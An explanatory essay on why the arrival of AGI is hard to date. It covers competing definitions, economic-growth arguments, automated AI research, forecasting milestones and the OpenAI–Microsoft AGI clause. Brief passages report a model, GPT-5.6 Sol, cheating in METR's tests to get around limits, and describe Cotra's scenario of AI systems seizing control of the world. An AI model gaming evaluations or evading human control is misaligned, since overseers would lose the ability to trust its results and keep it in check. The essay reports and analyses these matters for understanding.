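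The experts Information Age interviewed were unconvinced. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was sure someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures count against Astra only under something like the minimum rule, on which one trivial failure outweighs any number of successes. ARC Prize, whose test Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

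Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's declaration, and an equally good one not to declare that Astra falls short.

Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That doesn't make the claim false, but it makes the missing criterion matter more, because nobody can check the claim without one. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". At the launch he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. A term that vague can't support the claim that one particular model was the first AGI, though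 it may be adequate for describing an era.

### What a strict definition can do

A defender of the threshold view can accept everything above about vagueness and still have a date. Drunkenness has no exact starting point either, but the law sets an exact limit on a driver's blood alcohol, and a test shows whether a driver is over it. Disagreeing about where the limit should be doesn't make the result uncertain. In the same way, anyone can define "AGI", and the first system to satisfy that definition will do so on a particular day, whether or not others like the definition. On this view, OpenAI's agreed moment never came because nobody had agreed on a test beforehand.

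One commenter on *AGI is Here* defines an AGI as a system that does better than 50% of human participants on every computer task that testers can define. The commenter allows no exceptions, arguing that "general" has meaning only in contrast to "narrow" and that a system with gaps is still narrow, even if it is very useful. Another commenter replies that in practice a few unimportant failures would always remain, and people would be tempted to say that the system met the definition for most purposes.

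People can resist that temptation, so it is no objection to the definition. A better objection is that hardly any human would pass. If performance on the 20 tasks were independent, only about one person in a million would beat the median on all of them. Real abilities are correlated, so more people would manage it, but certainly far fewer than half. The definition would therefore date the arrival of something much more general than an ordinary person.

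Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a more forgiving test, with ten varied tasks, and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality, as AGI Society recounts. A definition like theirs can fix a date if it also specifies the test conditions. With a pass mark of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra would have failed with the standard setup and passed with the adapted one. The definition also has to specify which event counts as AGI's arrival. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release for extra safety testing, so the model existed before the public could use it. A date based on the end of training would be earlier than one based on release, and outsiders might not learn it until later.

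A precise definition isn't enough, however. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Financial accounts could have dated that to the quarter, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. A strict definition makes a date correct under that definition, but people still have to decide whether it describes something they care about. Ord's hikers need to know how poor the visibility must be before they rope themselves together, which they can decide before they set out. Knowing the exact edge of the cloud wouldn't help them.

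## Does it matter whether anyone names the moment?

The date of AGI's arrival would be worth settling if people should act differently afterwards. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety, whatever definition the company uses. Others reply that some specific new capabilities would matter a great deal, especially the ability to do AI research.

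### Why a declaration might change nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it quickly affected the war and world politics. They expect that nobody will be able to observe AGI's arrival, because no level of ability stands out as the one that counts, and that it will have no immediate effect on the world.

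Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no immediate effect because technologies spread slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy, because firms had to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments had to adapt the law. All of that work would remain after an announcement of AGI. For similar reasons, they doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Rivals catch up within months, and over decades it matters more how widely a country uses the technology.

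They also point out that human work changes, because people move to other tasks when automation makes one cheap. Suppose AI learns to do tasks that account for $60 of every $100 the economy produces. Their price falls by 90% and people buy twice as much, so the tasks are now worth $12. If the remaining work still brings in $40, the AI's tasks fall from 60% of economic value to 23%. Under OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", the system would stop being AGI without losing any ability.

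Narayanan and Kapoor think fears about AGI often confuse capability with power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, and power is its ability to change the world, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. Proving a theorem requires only capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments also require power. Since people decide how much power to grant, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point at which humans can no longer stay in control. They expect companies to have good commercial reasons to supervise their AI, and want regulation to add to those reasons where necessary.

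But a system's power depends partly on its capability. A more capable system can find more ways around the limits people set, so limits that hold for one system may not hold for its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol found ways around such limits when it cheated in METR's tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also find a flaw in every kind of definition. Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, depend on the world as much as on the system. However capable an AI is, it can't do the whole job of a medical researcher if society forbids it to run large experiments on people. Definitions based on internal workings, such as whether a system truly understands causes, are hard to apply because nobody can observe understanding directly, and systems without it have passed behavioural substitutes such as the Turing test. Most definitions use test scores, which encourage developers to build systems that do well on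 the tests but may not be useful elsewhere. This is why they think people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, once its effects are visible.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reached a similar verdict in a 2026 essay, but her objection is that the term hinders communication. "AGI" worked well when every real system was narrow, because it referred to something far off and the details hardly mattered. If AI had then progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Real models are much better at some things than at others, so years may pass between meeting one definition and meeting the next. Today one speaker may use "AGI" for o3 with tools and another for an AI that could run civilisation without people. That confusion would be a good reason to drop the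 word even if AI spread through the economy overnight.

### Would AGI show up in economic growth?

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, expects AGI to blend into the 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and couldn't find it. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store, and its effects arrived so slowly that they didn't stand out from the existing trend.

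Patel objected that the growth rate has changed before. By his figures, it rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution, which cut the time an economy takes to double from roughly 350 years to 35. Another tenfold rise would cut it to less than four. He thinks AGI could have this effect because, unlike earlier inventions, it would supply labour itself, as if billions of skilled people had arrived who could start companies and find their own place in the economy. Karpathy answered that computers had already taken over a lot of human labour without changing the trend, and that Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no historical precedent.

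Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution was such a jump. Growth became ten times faster, though someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not find one key invention. Karpathy was suspicious of the pre-industrial figures, but if they are even roughly right, AI could transform the economy even if nobody could identify the moment it arrived.

Karpathy's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Growth might have slowed without computers, so they could have made a large difference even though it held steady at 2%. If so, output figures would be a poor way to detect AGI, however much it mattered.

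He also doesn't think gradual change is necessarily safe. He thinks the most likely outcome is that people gradually lose understanding and control as they keep adding automation that fewer and fewer of them understand. The essay on Huxiu describes how a firm might lose its independence in this way. It redesigns its work around AI, cuts its spare staff and loses the skills it would need to go back, and no laboratory announces when this happens.

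### When AI does AI research

Until recently, a better model helped its users but did little to speed up development of the next one, because people did most of the research. If AI takes over that research, each improvement also speeds up the next. Past progress would then be a poor guide to the future, even if it had been gradual.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) builds a detailed scenario on this idea. A reader of the newsletter Interconnects summarised the core of it in a comment. AI first learns to do all the engineering in AI research, such as writing the code for experiments. From that point, human researchers without AI help might need another five years to build an AI that can do all AI research.

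But they would have AI help. Suppose it triples the pace of research, so that five years of work takes 20 months. If the new AI researchers then work at ten times the original pace, the next advance of the same size takes six months, and at thirty times the original pace it takes two months. An observer might see no jump in this sequence and still have far less time to react at the end than at the beginning.

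Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research can speed up so much, because it needs more than researchers. Experiments take computing time and money, some data comes only from the real world, and scientists tend to crowd around popular ideas. A simple formula shows how much a bottleneck can matter. If a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes everything else s times faster, then

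```
overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)
```

With w at 40%, even infinitely fast researchers would make the project only 2.5 times faster. With w at 5%, the limit is 20 times. The formula leaves out the possibility that better researchers choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Much of the disagreement about an "intelligence explosion" depends on how many experiments this can save.

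Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong here. Self-improving AI might cause some sudden effects even if most of the economy adapted slowly, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI would not help, since an AI could count as AGI while being far from able to improve itself, or the other way round. So they agree with people who expect an intelligence explosion that it is better to watch for automated research itself than for AGI.

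### Naming a specific change

Toner recommends more generally that anyone who says everything will be different after AGI should name the change they have in mind and explain why it would make the difference. Her examples include a self-sufficient AI population, and Cotra proposed another version of that idea in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has its own milestones for automated research.

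| Milestone | Test | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Faster AI research |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would sooner have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | An intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as people (Toner) | None given | Massive, permanent job losses |
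| Self-sufficient AI population (Cotra) | If everyone died, the AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely | AI could survive without people |
| AI that deserves moral consideration (Toner) | None given | Radically different treatment of AI |

These terms are clearer than "AGI" but still need careful reading. Under the definition in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an AI can be an Automated Coder while engineers are still useful. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with both AI and engineers, 60 with AI alone and 50 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so its AI qualifies, even though losing the engineers would cut its output by 40%. Companies don't face this choice in practice, so outsiders would have to estimate what a company would do.

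Even a goal with a more specific name than AGI needs a definition before anyone can tell whether work toward it is on schedule. OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2025 that they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they planned to "define what that means" at that point instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

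Cotra's milestone is the most demanding in the table. The AI systems would have to repair their own power supply, mine quartz, make it into chips and build data centres, all with robots. They would also need to discover new science as old sources of energy and materials ran out. In January 2026, Cotra thought AI systems that could do all this might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. She expected many people who say AGI is already here to find that view crazy. She saw this as an advantage of the milestone, because it makes clear a disagreement that people can miss when they use the word "AGI".

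Cotra's test depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that definitions of AGI ignore how people use it, though they would expect deployment to take much longer than Cotra does. She doubts that it would lag behind ability by more than a couple of years within the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and already automating its own work.

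Waiting for AI systems to become self-sufficient would be dangerous. Before then, they could not kill everyone without also destroying themselves, but Cotra thinks they could plausibly take control of the world and keep people to do the physical work. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few people still involved are replaceable. This makes her milestone imprecise too, but people would at least know what they were disagreeing about.

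### A forecast for 2027

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect one of the project's milestones, a Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

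Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That takes more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. By the formula above, if 40% of research time is spent waiting for experiments, the rest of the work would have to go about 3.2 times faster to produce that result.

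They then extended recent trends in several ways. A straight-line projection of "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. An exponential projection of employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

The forecast is less solid than the agreement between these methods suggests, because several of them rely on the same uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. In August, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive forecasting model, and METR couldn't firmly explain why that model had been wrong. METR also found in November that AI models designed useless tests of AI, which is a bad sign for their research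 taste.

The group's record can help readers decide how much to trust it. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared their scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, which means that a change they had expected to take a year would take 16 months. They could measure this because the scenario made specific predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Since the definition had stayed the same, readers could see that he had changed his mind about the future.

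### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, the arrival of AGI would have had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI later explained on its website that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. OpenAI wanted to stop a commercial partner from controlling a technology that it meant to benefit everyone.

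OpenAI's public definition of AGI was too vague for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a press report that traces the $100 billion profit test to a 2023 agreement. The sum was roughly the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, so the threshold's commercial purpose was clearly to let them earn their full return first.

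OpenAI still had the sole right to declare AGI, which gave it possible leverage over Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI jointly announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. In February 2026 they confirmed that the definition of AGI and the verification process had not changed. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced terms that no longer mentioned AGI.

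| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
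| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The new payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so under the clause every $10 billion that OpenAI earned before the panel's decision would have been worth $2 billion to Microsoft. When Brockman declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, none of the announced terms depended on whether he was right. Five months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel.

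The clause shows that naming the moment can matter because people have agreed that it will, even if nothing special happens to the technology. But such an agreement is awkward. The companies tried relying on a board, a profit figure and a panel before they chose fixed dates, partly, they said, for greater predictability. Fixed dates don't serve the clause's original purpose, because Microsoft will have a licence to use even an extremely powerful system if OpenAI builds it before 2032.

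### How to word a forecast

Ana and Ben are two imaginary forecasters who agree about everything AI will do over the next decade.

| End of year | Office tasks of up to a day that AI can do as well as a professional | Share of paid office work that AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% | 8% |
| 2029 | 96% | 20% |
| 2031 | 98% | 33% |
| 2033 | 99% | 44% |
| 2035 | 99% | 55% |

Ana calls a system AGI when it can do 90% of such tasks, so she forecasts AGI in 2027. Ben won't use the term until AI does most of the work, so he forecasts 2035. No test result could bring their forecasts closer, because they already expect the same results. Averaging their answers in a survey would give 2031, a year when neither expects anything special to happen. It is just as easy to mistake a shared date for agreement, since two people might both say 2030 when one expects a good office assistant and the other expects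 the end of paid employment.

Defining AGI in a forecasting question helps only if the definition separates what AI can do from how widely it is used. A forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. One reader wanted to bet against the forecaster on the share of these jobs that AI would take over. The outcome of that bet would depend on how quickly employers adopted AI, and they might do so slowly even if the forecast about ability were right. The reader also wanted to settle what "knowledge work" meant and to count new kinds of job created before the deadline, because AI could take over half of today's jobs while most people worked in new ones.

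A good question therefore describes an event that an outsider can check, and specifies who will check it and by when. For automated research, the question might be, "By 31 December 2028, will METR report that AI systems at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI chose, ran and interpreted all of that company's model-training experiments for three months, without human researchers?" It should also cover what happens if METR can't get access. If the question uses a test score, it has to specify the software around the model and how cheating is treated, because both can change the result. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by more than 35 points between two setups, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR counted cheating.

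Forecasters should also state any conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, but they are urging the industry to pause or slow down. If no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027, they may have been wrong about the technology, or the industry may have taken their advice. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance if there is no slowdown and 0% if there is one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 42%. Another forecaster who rules out a slowdown but is less optimistic about the technology could also say 42%, so forecasters should give the chance of a slowdown separately from the chance of reaching the milestone without one.

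Finally, question writers should ask for the probability of the event by each of several dates, because a single year is ambiguous. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and each later year less than 10% can truthfully name 2027 as the most likely year while thinking AGI will probably arrive after 2029.
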